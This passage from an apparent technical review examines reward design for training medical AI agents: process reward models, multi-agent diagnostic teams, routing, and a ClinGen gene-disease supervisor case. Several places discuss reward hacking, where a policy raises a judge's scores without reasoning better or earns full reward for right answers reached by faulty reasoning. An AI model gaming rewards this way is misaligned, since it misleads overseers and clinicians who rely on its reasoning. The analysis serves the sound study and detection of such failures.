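DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons: general reasoning does not divide neatly into small steps, it is difficult to tell whether a step is right, and a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline to stay up to date. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek still used learned rewards for human preferences in the last stage of training the full model, whereas the first version used only fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

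The medical designs mostly avoid the problem of defining a step. FaithMed's steps end when the policy searches or answers, and MedAgent-R1 checks individual claims in a summary. Any system that acts in turns has similar boundaries, and the per-turn rewards for patient consultations, discussed in a later section, rely on them. These units can still be too large. A FaithMed step may contain a sound inference about the calf and a false one about D-dimer, and both receive the same advantage.

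Judging reasoning steps remains difficult. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRM scores as often noisy, and the modest agreement between FaithMed's two judges also suggests that step judgements are unreliable. MedAgent-R1 gets better agreement by having its judge decide only whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true or the inference sound. On 200 annotated pairs, the judge caught 84.2% of unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. This is accurate enough to be useful, but it leaves much of clinical reasoning unjudged.

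The evidence is against DeepSeek's claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking, but it is too limited to settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues blame summing step scores more than PRMs themselves, and MedAgent-R1 showed no clear gaming in 1,000 updates. FaithMed ran for 300 updates. These were small models and short runs, and DeepSeek was writing about training at a much larger scale. FaithMed and MedAgent-R1 also kept a reward for the right answer, which limits how much a policy can gain just by scoring well with the judge.

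None of the three medical projects retrained a judge as its policy changed. CRPO used only fixed rules, FaithMed used a prompted commercial model, and Chen and colleagues checked every 200 updates whether their judge's scores had drifted and were ready to rescale them. For a longer run, a developer should also use a second judge, separate from the reward, to grade a fixed set of cases at regular intervals, with clinicians checking a sample. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's stay flat or fall, the policy has probably learned to raise the first judge's scores without reasoning better, and training should stop until someone has read the rollouts.

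## Dividing diagnostic work among several agents

The rewards described so far train a single policy. Some developers instead divide a case among several agents, much as a hospital divides it among departments. Each agent writes its own report, which gives a judge more to check, but findings can get lost or distorted when one agent hands over to another. The first question is therefore whether a team outperforms a single model.

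### Do teams beat a single model?

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared six published medical multi-agent systems with single models in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran each system with four underlying models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, three of text questions and three about medical images. All the agents in a system used the same model, so any difference between the system's score and that model's own score came from how the agents worked together. The systems organise the work differently. In MedAgents, a coordinating agent recruits specialists, merges their opinions into a report and sends it back to them until they agree. In ReConcile, agents without assigned roles read one another's answers and then vote, and more confident votes count for more.

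The multi-agent teams scored higher than the single model in 57 of the 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70. Averaged over datasets and models, the single model scored 73.7% and the six teams scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. Each comparison used only about 100 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The teams did best on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard exam questions, where they scored higher in 13 comparisons and lower in 6. They scored higher in 4 and lower in 17 on the pathology images of PathVQA. The single models were told to answer briefly and used one call per question, so the teams used far more computation.

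Zhu and colleagues then looked at how the teams reached their answers. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 discussion logs, and two clinicians consolidated its labels into ten types of failure. Two clinical experts checked 360 further logs and found no other types. An automatic auditor then looked for the ten types in all 14,400 cases (six systems, 24 combinations of dataset and model, 100 questions each). Each percentage below is a share of the cases in which the auditor checked for that type of failure.

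| Stage | Failure | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports a finding that contradicts the case | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | An agent ignores the image or avoids the question about it | 4.6% |
| Discussion | The system recruits the wrong specialties | 22.7% |
| Discussion | An agent's reply lacks the knowledge its role calls for | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their first views and add nothing | 98.4% |
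| Discussion | Agents leave incompatible claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
| Decision | The deciding agent trusts a view because of who gave it | 28.8% |
| Decision | The deciding agent overlooks contradictions in the supporting arguments | 5.5% |
| Decision | The deciding agent reverses itself without new information | 18.5% |

In one pathology question, an agent picked the right option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later agents relied on this mistake, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. When such a shared answer is correct, an outcome reward gives all three arguments the same score.

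Some of the figures sound worse than they are. A case counts towards the 98.4% after a single repetition of a first view, which does no harm if that view was right and complete. Trust in an agent's role affected 35.3% of first-round syntheses and 68.8% of third-round ones, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias strengthens over time. But several of the systems stop as soon as their agents agree, so mostly disputed cases reach a third round, and these may have been more prone to the bias from the start.

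The auditor was Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. To validate it, three physicians independently judged each of 400 instances, 20 flagged and 20 unflagged for each type of failure. By majority vote, they overturned 48 of the 200 flags and found six missed failures among the 200 unflagged instances. The auditor's average F1 score was 0.845 and its average sensitivity was 96.5%.

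That sensitivity is too high because the auditor had flagged half the sample. If it flags only 5 instances in 100, the same error rates imply about four real failures among the flagged instances and three among the rest, so the auditor would catch little more than half of the failures. The published F1 scores also imply that the physicians upheld only 13 of the 20 flags for false findings and 12 of the 20 for missing specialist knowledge. The frequencies in the table are therefore rough estimates.

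### Four arrangements for rare diseases

*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested four arrangements of one model, GPT-5.1, on 302 cases from clinical reports. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, giving full credit for the right disease and half credit for a closely related one. The last column shows how often the exact name of the right disease appeared anywhere in the agents' exchange.

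| Arrangement | How it reaches a diagnosis | Score | Right disease named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Names the most likely disease | 48.5% | Not measured |
| Hierarchy | A resident lists three diseases, a senior resident keeps two and an attending physician picks one | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Panel | A pathologist, an internist and a radiologist work separately, and a chairman decides | 49.8% | 51.3% |
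| Debate | One agent proposes, a critic attacks, the proposer replies and a judge decides | 27.3% | 44.0% |

The hierarchy's lead over the single agent amounts to four or five cases out of 302, which could easily be chance. The panel scored much higher than the single agent on respiratory diseases (5.0 against 1.4 out of 10), but with 33 disease categories averaging nine cases each, such differences are unreliable.

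The debate's result is too poor to be due to chance. The critic had to find evidence against the first diagnosis even when that diagnosis was strong, and Almasoud concludes that this led the judge to reject correct diagnoses. He measures the problem by subtracting the score from the last column, which gives a "Reasoning Gap" of 16.7 points. The subtraction mixes two scales, because the score allows synonyms and half credit while the last column requires an exact keyword. The published protocol also seems to give the judge the debate but not the case itself, in which case the judge would have had little to assess except how persuasive each side was. The result is good evidence against requiring a critic to object in this way, but much weaker evidence against debate in general.

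The two studies show that prompting one model to play several roles adds little accuracy, and they identify errors that training would need to correct. Neither study trained any agents, so they do not show how often trained agents would make those errors. With training, a deciding agent might learn to check each specialist's claim against the case, or it might learn to follow the role that is right most often. An outcome reward would encourage either habit as long as the answers were right.

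### Choosing the roles and the learners

Multi-agent diagnostic systems divide the work in different ways. In one common design, a triage doctor picks a specialty, specialists give opinions and an attending physician decides. In another, a router picks one specialist at a time and reads each opinion before choosing the next specialist. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), the subject of the next section, describes a gene–disease system that has a supervisor with six agents, each of which assesses one kind of evidence. Other systems pair a doctor with a simulated patient.

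The developer must also choose which agents to train. If the specialists stay fixed, they can be large commercial models whose weights the developer cannot change, and the developer can collect their opinions once and reuse them throughout training. But the learning agent adapts to those specialists' particular mistakes, so some of what it learns may no longer apply if the developer later replaces them.

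Either way, the developer has to decide which agent earned the reward. Suppose a radiology agent summarises the breathless man's scan report and an attending agent makes the diagnosis. They reach the correct diagnosis in five of eight attempts. In one of the three failures, the radiology agent overlooks the line reporting a clot and writes that the scan is clear. The attending agent concludes that an embolism is unlikely and diagnoses pneumonia. If the agents share a GRPO outcome reward, every successful attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and every failed one −1.29. The attending agent therefore receives −1.29 for a sound inference from a false summary, and training makes it less likely to rely on summaries that report a clear scan. If the radiology agent is not being trained, it does not change, even though it made the mistake.

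One remedy is to keep the false summary and have the attending agent answer from it eight times. If all eight answers are pneumonia, the rewards and advantages are all 0, which removes the unfair penalty. But if one attempt names embolism, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. That attempt gets the same reward whether it noticed that the swollen calf did not fit a clear scan or just guessed.

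To measure the radiology agent's share of the blame, the developer can also run the attending agent on a correct summary. If the team succeeds in seven of eight attempts with the correct summary and in one of eight with the false one, the misreading lowered the average reward by 0.75, and the radiology agent should receive that penalty. This method requires extra runs and a correct summary. Under process supervision that treats an agent's report as a step, a judge would compare the summary with the scan report and find the mistake directly, whatever the final diagnosis.

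### MMedAgent-RL: learning when to overrule specialists

*MMedAgent-RL* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents to answer questions about medical images. A triage doctor agent chooses a specialty, three specialist agents answer separately, and an attending physician agent reads their answers and decides. The triage doctor and attending physician are 7-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO. The specialists are commercial models used without further training, and the best version uses OpenAI's o3.

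Triage was easy. The correct specialty depends on the type of image, so a pathology slide, for example, should go to a pathologist. The model chose correctly in 81% to 96% of cases before any training. The attending physician has a harder task because it must use good advice without copying bad advice.

Xia and colleagues sorted the training questions by how many of the three specialists were right, and trained the attending physician on the groups in order:

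| Stage | Specialists' answers | What the attending physician should learn | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All right | To use reliable advice | 0.0001 |
| Medium | Some right | To choose between conflicting opinions | 0.005 |
| Hard | All wrong | To overrule a unanimous mistake | 0.03 |

The exploration bonus rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A larger bonus makes the policy try more varied answers. As in the first remedy above, the specialists' answers stay the same across the eight rollouts for each question. On a hard question, the rare rollout that correctly contradicts all three specialists therefore gets a large advantage.

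The full system averaged 73.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for the untrained 7B model alone. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked explanations, with GPT-4o as its specialist, averaged 64.5%. The full system's score is about 13% higher than that in relative terms, whereas the abstract gives a gain of 23.6% over strong baselines.

Much of the accuracy seems to come from the specialists. With three GPT-4o specialists in place of o3, the system scored 70.9%. GPT-4o alone scored 68.8%, or 70.1% when it answered several times and kept its most consistent answer. With only one GPT-4o specialist, the system scored 62.9%, well below GPT-4o alone. The tables give no score for o3 alone, so it is unclear whether the best version of the system, which uses o3 specialists, outperforms o3 itself.

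Average accuracy on four of the benchmarks was 59.3% without the curriculum, 65.1% after the easy stage, 71.5% after the medium stage and 73.2% after the hard stage. Another table gives 65.4% for what seems to be the same starting point, which would nearly halve the gain. Each stage also added training, and the published ablations do not include a run on the same questions in random order, so they cannot show that the order helped. The paper's theorem in favour of curricula works best when the ideal policy changes little between stages, which is doubtful here because following the specialists is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

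The triage ablation is also hard to interpret. Replacing the trained triage doctor with the untrained one lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, by 5.2 points. But the untrained model chose the wrong specialty for only 3.8% of those questions, so better referrals cannot account for the whole difference.

A separate test used 400 questions that all three specialists had answered wrongly. The trained attending physician got 26.5% right on PathVQA and 23.0% on OmniMedVQA, compared with 10.0% and 7.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training made the model disagree with the specialists more often. Xia and colleagues suggest that it learned to pick out the valid parts of their reasoning, but the paper's PathVQA examples are yes/no questions. If most of the 200 PathVQA questions were also yes/no, random guessing would have scored about 50%, and the trained model still followed the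 specialists' unanimous wrong answers far too often.

Neither the reward nor any of the measures assessed the quality of the reasoning. A rollout earned 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for the right format. In one published example, the model correctly chose the option "pancreas" for an ultrasound image, but its explanation described a disorder of the plantar fascia, a band of tissue in the sole of the foot. In another, it answered a question about a tumour correctly after stating that the microscope slide showed the same foot disorder. The paper's captions present both as successful image interpretation, and both would have earned the full reward.

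### MedRoute: learning whom to consult next

Vayani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) trained only the router in *MedRoute*. They built the pool of specialists by asking GPT-4.1-mini which three to seven specialists each question needed and keeping the most frequent suggestions, about 50 to 60 for general datasets. The router is a small network built on GPT-2, an early language model. It reads the question, a caption of any image and the opinions so far, then picks the next specialist or stops. A moderator then reads all the opinions and answers the question. GPT-4.1-mini serves as the moderator and every specialist.

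The reward depends on the final answer and the number of consultations:

$$r = 0.98^{\,l} \times c$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $l$ is the number of consultations. A right answer earns 0.98 after one consultation and 0.94 after three, which should discourage unnecessary referrals. The router's advantage comes from comparing several attempts at the same question, as in GRPO. Vayani and colleagues describe the task as a credit assignment problem because the effect of each referral is visible only in the final diagnosis. However, their solution applies one outcome to all the referrals in an attempt. If a neurologist contributes nothing and a radiologist then finds the answer, both referrals receive credit.

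The discount for long consultations may also have had no effect. The paper describes generating up to eight attempts per question and stopping at the first correct one. Each group would then contain at most one reward above zero, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of that reward's size. With three wrong attempts and one correct one, the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 whether its reward is 0.98 or 0.94. The discount could favour shorter consultations only if a group contained at least two correct attempts of different lengths.

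The gains over GPT-4.1-mini alone were mostly small:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini alone | MedRoute | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.9% | 88.8% | 37 of 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | 34.5% | 38.6% | 41 of 1,000 |
| PMC-VQA | 58.6% | 59.3% | 14 of 2,000 |
| DeepLesion | 45.4% | 45.5% | 5 of 4,736 |
| PathVQA | 40.6% | 41.3% | 48 of 6,719 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 10.9% | 18.2% | About 1,290 of 17,853 |

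The chest X-ray result is the clearest improvement, although both scores are low for a test with 15 options. The PubMedQA scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The single models in Zhu and colleagues' study scored 71% to 79% on that dataset, so the question format or grading probably differed. Vayani and colleagues report larger gains over MAM, an earlier multi-agent system, but they had to reconstruct part of its code, and in their tests MAM scored below GPT-4.1-mini alone on four of the five main benchmarks.

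With a weaker underlying model, Medichat-Llama3-8B, the MedRoute team did worse than a single agent, scoring 42.0% on MedQA compared with 45.7%. The paper does not compare learned routing with randomly chosen specialists or a fixed set of the same size, so it is unclear how much of any gain comes from the routing and how much from asking the model several times.

Vayani and colleagues also describe the system as much faster, but they publish no times, costs or numbers of calls. Three specialists and a moderator need four calls, compared with one for a single model, and captioning an image takes another. If MedRoute costs four times as much per question, each additional right answer on MedQA costs about as much as 100 single-model answers. That might be worthwhile in medicine, but MedRoute is poor value on DeepLesion.

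As in MMedAgent-RL, the reward and the results both assess only the answer. The grading instructions for multiple-choice questions even require accepting a correct option when the reasoning behind it is wrong. A router could therefore learn to consult a haematologist agent that always claims a raised D-dimer proves a clot, if this led to enough correct answers.

### Training several agents together

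Xia and colleagues also trained their triage doctor and attending physician at the same time, which gave an average of 73.1%, compared with 73.0% when they trained the two separately. This is a weak test of joint training, because the specialists stayed fixed and the triage doctor had little left to learn.

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a group of agents together to write radiology reports. Several agents each cover one region of the image, and another combines their work into a report. The method extends GSPO, which is related to GRPO but adjusts the probability of a whole piece of text instead of treating each token separately. Every agent receives the same advantage, but the size of its update also depends on how far its own policy has moved since it wrote the text. If the agent covering the heart is right and the agent covering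 the lungs reports a shadow that isn't there, both still receive the same low advantage. However, the method scores the report with clinically verifiable rewards, which can cover more of the agents' work than a reward for a single multiple-choice answer.

*Grounded by Experience* (2025) trains two agents together for healthcare prediction, so that retrieving information and using it become parts of one decision process. It uses a multi-agent form of PPO, the older alternative to GRPO. Part of the reward separates correct reasoning paths from incorrect ones. The value of this reward for clinical reasoning depends on whether a "correct" path is medically sound or merely ends in the right prediction.

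Adding more roles does not necessarily solve the credit problem. *ClinVerse* (Chen, 2026) describes a training environment with six clinical roles and 150,000 cases derived from health records, in which a doctor agent gathers evidence and makes the diagnosis. Nine training methods improved diagnosis, with rewards based on scores for complete attempts. Such a score can include more than the final answer, but it does not show which agent or step caused a failure. To test whether finer credit helps, a developer could train the same team twice on the same cases, once with a shared reward and once with a separate score for each agent's report, and have clinicians compare the reports and the diagnoses.

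## A worked case: training a supervisor agent to assess gene–disease evidence

Most of the teams described so far learned only from whether the final answer was right. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee and colleagues (February 2026) also rewarded a supervisor agent for consulting the right sub-agents. The agents judge how strongly published research supports the claim that faults in a given gene cause a given disease. Experts had already recorded which kinds of evidence they found in which articles, so Lee and colleagues could take process labels from those records instead of asking clinicians to write new ones.

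### How ClinGen grades the evidence

The records come from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a project funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health. *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* (Riggs, 2026) reports 45 active expert panels that assess gene–disease evidence across 17 clinical domains. Laboratories can use the panels' conclusions to decide which genes to include in a diagnostic test. If a test includes a gene with weak evidence, a doctor may blame a child's illness on a harmless variant and stop looking for the real cause.

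A curator searches the literature and decides which disease the record covers, then scores the evidence from each article. According to ClinGen's *About Gene-Disease Clinical Validity Curation*, software calculates a class, and the expert panel reviews it before publication. The rules below come from version 9 of ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022). ClinGen has since moved to version 10.

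| Class | Points (out of 18) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No Known Disease Relationship | Does not apply | Nobody has reported a disease-causing variant of the gene in humans |
| Limited | 0.1–6 | The link is plausible but the evidence is thin |
| Moderate | 7–11 | Other groups may not have confirmed the link yet |
| Strong | 12–18 | Usually too recent to have stood the test of time |
| Definitive | 12–18 | Repeated publications have upheld the link over three years or more |

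Up to 12 of the 18 points can come from genetic evidence, such as patients who carry a damaging variant, families in which the variant and the disease occur together, and comparisons between patients and healthy people. Experiments can add up to 6 points. ClinGen recognises six kinds of experimental evidence, which it groups, and it caps the points from each group.

| Kind of evidence | What the experiment shows | Default points | Limit |
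|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemical function | The gene's product does the same job as the products of other genes known to cause the disease, or a job that fits the symptoms | 0.5 | 2 for function, interaction and expression together |
| Protein interaction | The product interacts with a protein already linked to the disease | 0.5 | As above |
| Expression | The gene is active in the affected tissue, or its activity is abnormal in patients | 0.5 | As above |
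| Functional alteration | Cultured cells with a disrupted gene behave as they do in the disease | 1 for patients' cells, 0.5 for others | 2 |
| Model systems | An animal or a realistic tissue model with a disrupted gene develops features of the disease | 2 for an animal, 1 for a tissue model | 4 for models and rescue together |
| Rescue | Restoring the gene or its product, or blocking a harmful variant, reverses those features | 2 in a human or animal, 1 in cells | As above |

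Curators can award more or less than the default, but experimental evidence alone cannot raise a gene above Limited. If nobody has reported a disease-causing variant in humans, the gene stays classified as No Known Disease Relationship, even when animal evidence looks convincing. A panel can move the calculated class up or down by one level if it records its reason.

### Turning the records into a training task

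Lee and colleagues used 1,375 ClinGen records. Each record has a gene, a disease, one or more research articles, the curators' annotations of the experimental evidence in those articles, and the panel's final class. They split the records by expert panel, with 931 for training, 224 for validation and 220 for testing. This split is more demanding than a random one because the supervisor has to assess records from panels it was not trained on. The mix of classes may also differ between training and test, since some fields have studied their genes for longer than others.

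The supervisor is a Qwen3 model with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It has six sub-agents, one for each kind of experimental evidence. Each sub-agent reads the full text of one article and determines whether it contains that kind of evidence and, if so, which subtype. For example, the rescue agent distinguishes between rescue in a human, an animal, a cell culture model and a patient's cells. There are 16 subtypes in all. Training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per case and updates only the supervisor. The run was short, with about 290 batches of 16 cases over five passes through the training set.

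Lee and colleagues also trained a single agent to do the whole task. It reads the same abstracts, can fetch the full text of any article, and names the class and evidence subtypes itself.

Both systems have to predict ClinGen's final class but are prompted to base it on experimental evidence. The published prompts list the five classes without ClinGen's definitions or points, so a model has to learn what "Definitive" means from the rewards.

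### One case from plan to verdict

One published example concerns the gene OCRL and oculocerebrorenal syndrome, also called Lowe syndrome, an inherited disease of the eyes, brain and kidneys. The case has a single article, a study of zebrafish. The supervisor is the 4-billion-parameter model trained with both process and outcome rewards.

The supervisor starts by reading the abstract and writing a plan. In the study, zebrafish embryos with too little OCRL protein developed neurological defects like those of patients, and the abstract mentions rescue experiments. The supervisor decides to consult the model-systems and rescue agents. It considers the other four agents but finds nothing in the abstract for them to assess.

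The supervisor then calls both agents in one batch. Each call names the agent, the article, the gene and the disease. The supervisor has only one turn for calls, so it cannot consult another agent if a reply raises a new question.

The model-systems agent replies that the fish had brain cysts and smaller brains and eyes, and were more prone to seizures when overheated. The rescue agent replies that working OCRL at least partly restored brain and eye size. Each reply, or observation, also names a subtype and includes a short explanation.

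Finally, the supervisor reads the observations and gives its verdict, "Definitive". This matches ClinGen's classification, and the two subtypes match the curators' annotations, so the team scores full marks on every measure.

At test time, as in this example, untrained sub-agents write the observations and sometimes make mistakes. During training, the supervisor instead receives the curators' correct annotations for whichever agents it calls. This means sub-agents don't have to read full articles in every rollout. It also avoids penalising the supervisor for a sub-agent's mistake, as in the earlier scan example. But a supervisor trained only on correct replies has no incentive to learn to question them. MMedAgent-RL, by contrast, deliberately trained its attending physician on cases that the specialists got wrong.

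### How the rewards work

The outcome reward depends on how close the verdict is to ClinGen's class. The right class earns 4 points, and a verdict one class off earns 2. Partial credit makes sense because the classes are ordered. Strong and Definitive even require the same number of evidence points, and differ mainly in whether the finding has held up over time.

The process reward compares the supervisor's calls with the calls that the curators' annotations require. It starts from an F1 score, $s$, which is high only if the supervisor makes most of the required calls and few unnecessary ones. Lee and colleagues cube this score and stretch it to a range from −4 to 4, which amounts to

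$$r_{\text{process}} = 8s^3 - 4$$

There is also a penalty for badly formatted output, which the following examples leave out. The OCRL case requires one call to the model-systems agent and one to the rescue agent.

| Agents called in the OCRL case | F1 | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model systems and rescue | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| Both, plus one unnecessary agent | 0.800 | 0.10 |
| Model systems only | 0.667 | −1.63 |
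| All six | 0.500 | −3.00 |
| Only unnecessary agents | 0.000 | −4.00 |

The reward reaches zero at an F1 of about 0.79. Its sign matters little because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Cubing F1 matters more because it widens the gap between a perfect set of calls and a nearly perfect one. One unnecessary call lowers the reward by 3.90 points here, compared with 1.60 if the reward rose linearly with F1 from −4 to 4. This strongly discourages the supervisor from calling every agent just in case.

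The mixed reward combines the two. Suppose it weights them equally and the supervisor attempts the OCRL case eight times, producing two rollouts of each type in the next table. The last two columns show the advantage GRPO would give each rollout.

| Calls | Verdict | Outcome reward | Process reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | Definitive | 4 | 4.00 | +1.00 | +1.28 |
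| Both agents | Strong | 2 | 4.00 | −1.00 | +0.61 |
| Model systems only | Definitive | 4 | −1.63 | +1.00 | −0.61 |
| Model systems only | Strong | 2 | −1.63 | −1.00 | −1.28 |

With outcome rewards only, the rollout that missed the rescue evidence gets as much reward as the one that found it. Training with the mixed reward makes the incomplete rollout less likely, even though its verdict is right. But the second type of rollout now has a positive advantage, so training makes its slightly wrong verdict more likely along with its correct calls.

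One of the paper's equations multiplies the process reward by 4 a second time. The reward would then range from −16 to 16, which does not match the range that Lee and colleagues state, so the extra factor is probably a misprint. With it, the four advantages would be +1.08, +0.91, −0.91 and −1.08, and the verdict would have very little influence on training. Anyone copying the method should check the released code before relying on the published equation.

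Process supervision has a narrow meaning in this system. The reward depends on which agents the supervisor called and which articles it called them on. It does not depend on the reasons in the plan, on whether the supervisor understood the replies, or on how it got from the replies to a verdict. The reward therefore covers one part of procedural alignment, as the first section uses the term.

### What training changed

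The table gives the results on the 220 test cases. "Exact" is the share of cases in which a system found every annotated evidence subtype and no others. The team consists of the supervisor and its six untrained sub-agents.

| Model and training | Single agent: verdict | Single agent: evidence F1 | Single agent: exact | Team: verdict | Team: call F1 | Team: evidence F1 | Team: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
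| 1.7B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.171 | 0.0% | 31.4% | 0.467 | 0.353 | 1.4% |
| 1.7B, outcome only | 77.7% | 0.164 | 8.2% | 78.6% | 0.383 | 0.184 | 10.9% |
| 1.7B, mixed | 78.2% | 0.575 | 33.2% | 75.0% | 0.485 | 0.501 | 29.1% |
| 4B, untrained | 4.5% | 0.367 | 3.2% | 19.5% | 0.504 | 0.417 | 6.8% |
| 4B, outcome only | 78.2% | 0.286 | 9.5% | 73.2% | 0.479 | 0.392 | 4.5% |
| 4B, mixed | 78.6% | 0.557 | 38.2% | 73.2% | 0.588 | 0.520 | 29.1% |
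| 8B, untrained | 7.7% | 0.324 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 0.436 | 0.469 | 9.5% |
| 8B, outcome only | 76.4% | 0.300 | 11.8% | 70.5% | 0.426 | 0.396 | 7.7% |
| 8B, mixed | 79.5% | 0.565 | 32.3% | 71.8% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 32.7% |

Outcome-only training greatly raised verdict accuracy but lowered every F1 score, likely because the outcome reward reinforced poor calls whenever the verdict was right. Lee and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing kept the supervisor close to how it originally made calls.

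With outcome-only training, the exact-match score for evidence rose in four of the six settings, so the paper's conclusion that this training made every process measure worse is not quite right. Perhaps these models learned to report fewer kinds of evidence. The exact-match score can then rise while F1 falls, because a one-item list can be exactly right for an article with one kind of evidence but is badly incomplete for an article with three.

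The mixed reward produced much better evidence scores in every setting. For the 4B team, evidence F1 rose from 0.392 to 0.520, while the verdict was right in 161 of 220 cases under both rewards. Cases with an exactly correct set of calls rose from 18 to 100, and cases with an exactly correct set of evidence rose from 10 to 64. These gains are far too large to be chance variation among the test cases.

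The same counts show that a right verdict is a poor guide to whether the work behind it was sound. After outcome-only training, at least 151 of the 161 right verdicts came with a wrong or incomplete set of evidence. After mixed training, at least 97 right verdicts still did.

Part of the gain in F1 comes from undoing the damage done by outcome-only training. The mixed reward raised evidence F1 by 0.128 over outcome-only training, but by 0.103 over the untrained 4B team. Some of the gain also follows almost automatically from better calls, since a sub-agent cannot find evidence in an article it never reads. Comparing the team with a supervisor that calls all six agents for every article would show how much of the remaining error comes from the sub-agents' reading, because an unnecessary call does not lower the evidence scores if the sub-agent correctly reports that it found nothing. It would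 also show how much accuracy, if any, the team gives up to save calls.

The evidence for better verdicts is much weaker. With 220 cases and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{220}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues point out that the mixed reward beat the outcome reward on verdicts in four of six settings. Those four gains amount to one, one, three and seven cases. One of the other settings was a tie, and in the last, the 1.7B team, the mixed reward lost eight cases. The table also gives no ranges for repeated training runs, which can differ by several points. The safest reading is that the process reward neither helped nor harmed the verdicts by an amount that this test could detect.

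The abstract makes the result look better than this by combining figures from two experiments. It gives the 4B team an accuracy of 0.750 with the mixed reward, compared with 0.732 for outcome-only training, and an evidence F1 of 0.520. In the main results, the team with an F1 of 0.520 had an accuracy of 0.732, the same as with outcome-only training. The 4B team reached 0.750 only in a separate experiment that also trained its sub-agents, and its evidence F1 in that experiment was 0.512.

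In that experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one shared model on high-quality examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and used it for all six sub-agents. The number of cases with an exactly correct set of evidence rose by four for the 1.7B team, seven for the 4B team and one for the 8B team. Evidence F1 rose only for the 1.7B team. These changes are too small to support the paper's description of the gains as synergistic. The supervisor and the sub-agents also learned separately, so the experiment doesn't test joint training.

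### Do the verdicts depend on the evidence?

A system could score well on verdicts without reading any evidence if most of the test cases belong to one class. Lee and colleagues do not report the score from always choosing the most common class, which is the paper's most important missing number. The closest available figures come from *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* (2025), in which the panel classed 78 of 111 gene–disease relationships as Definitive, 9 as Strong, 15 as Moderate and 9 as Limited. A system that always answered "Definitive" would score 70.3% on those relationships. The trained models in the table scored between 70.5% and 79.5%.

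One panel's records are not a reliable sample of the whole test set, so the real share of Definitive cases could be well above or below 70%. Anyone with the test data could quickly check this by counting the cases in each class. Until then, the rise from 19.5% to 73.2% that the abstract reports for the 4B team is very weak evidence that training taught the supervisor to weigh evidence, because the supervisor might mostly have learned which answer is usually right.

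Two other results support this interpretation. Training the 1.7B single agent with the mixed reward instead of the outcome reward raised its evidence F1 from 0.164 to 0.575, but it gave the correct verdict in only one more case out of 220. If the verdicts depended on the evidence, such a large improvement in finding it should have changed more of them. The three single agents also had almost the same accuracy after outcome-only training, despite their different sizes, as one would expect if they had all learned to favour the same class.

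ClinGen's scoring rules may explain this. By default, the zebrafish model in the OCRL case is worth 2 points and the rescue another 2. Those 4 points put the evidence from this article in the Limited class, as would the maximum of 6 points for experiments. To reach Definitive, ClinGen must have had at least 6 points of genetic evidence from elsewhere. The supervisor nevertheless called the link Definitive and wrote that "the available evidence is sufficient and comprehensive". In another published example, about a gene for Treacher Collins syndrome (a disorder of facial development), it reached the same verdict from a single zebrafish model, worth 2 points by default.

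Both rollouts reach the right verdict and earn the full mixed reward, but their inference is wrong by ClinGen's standard. A supervisor that correctly applied ClinGen's points to the experiments it was given would answer "Limited" and lose reward, because the target class also reflects genetic evidence that the supervisor has no instructions to assess. The task design therefore encourages right answers based on faulty reasoning, which process supervision is meant to correct.

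It may also explain why the untrained models did so badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right verdict in 20.9% of cases, both alone and as a supervisor. GPT-5-mini was right in 20.9% alone and 19.1% as a supervisor. The untrained 4B model scored 4.5% alone, far below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. A cautious model given one or two experiments and no genetic evidence would rarely answer "Definitive", and under ClinGen's rules that caution would often be correct.

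The finding that the process reward improved the choice of agents and the recovery of evidence still holds. If anything, this strengthens the case for a process reward, since an outcome reward can do little to discourage unsound reasoning that easily reaches the right answer.

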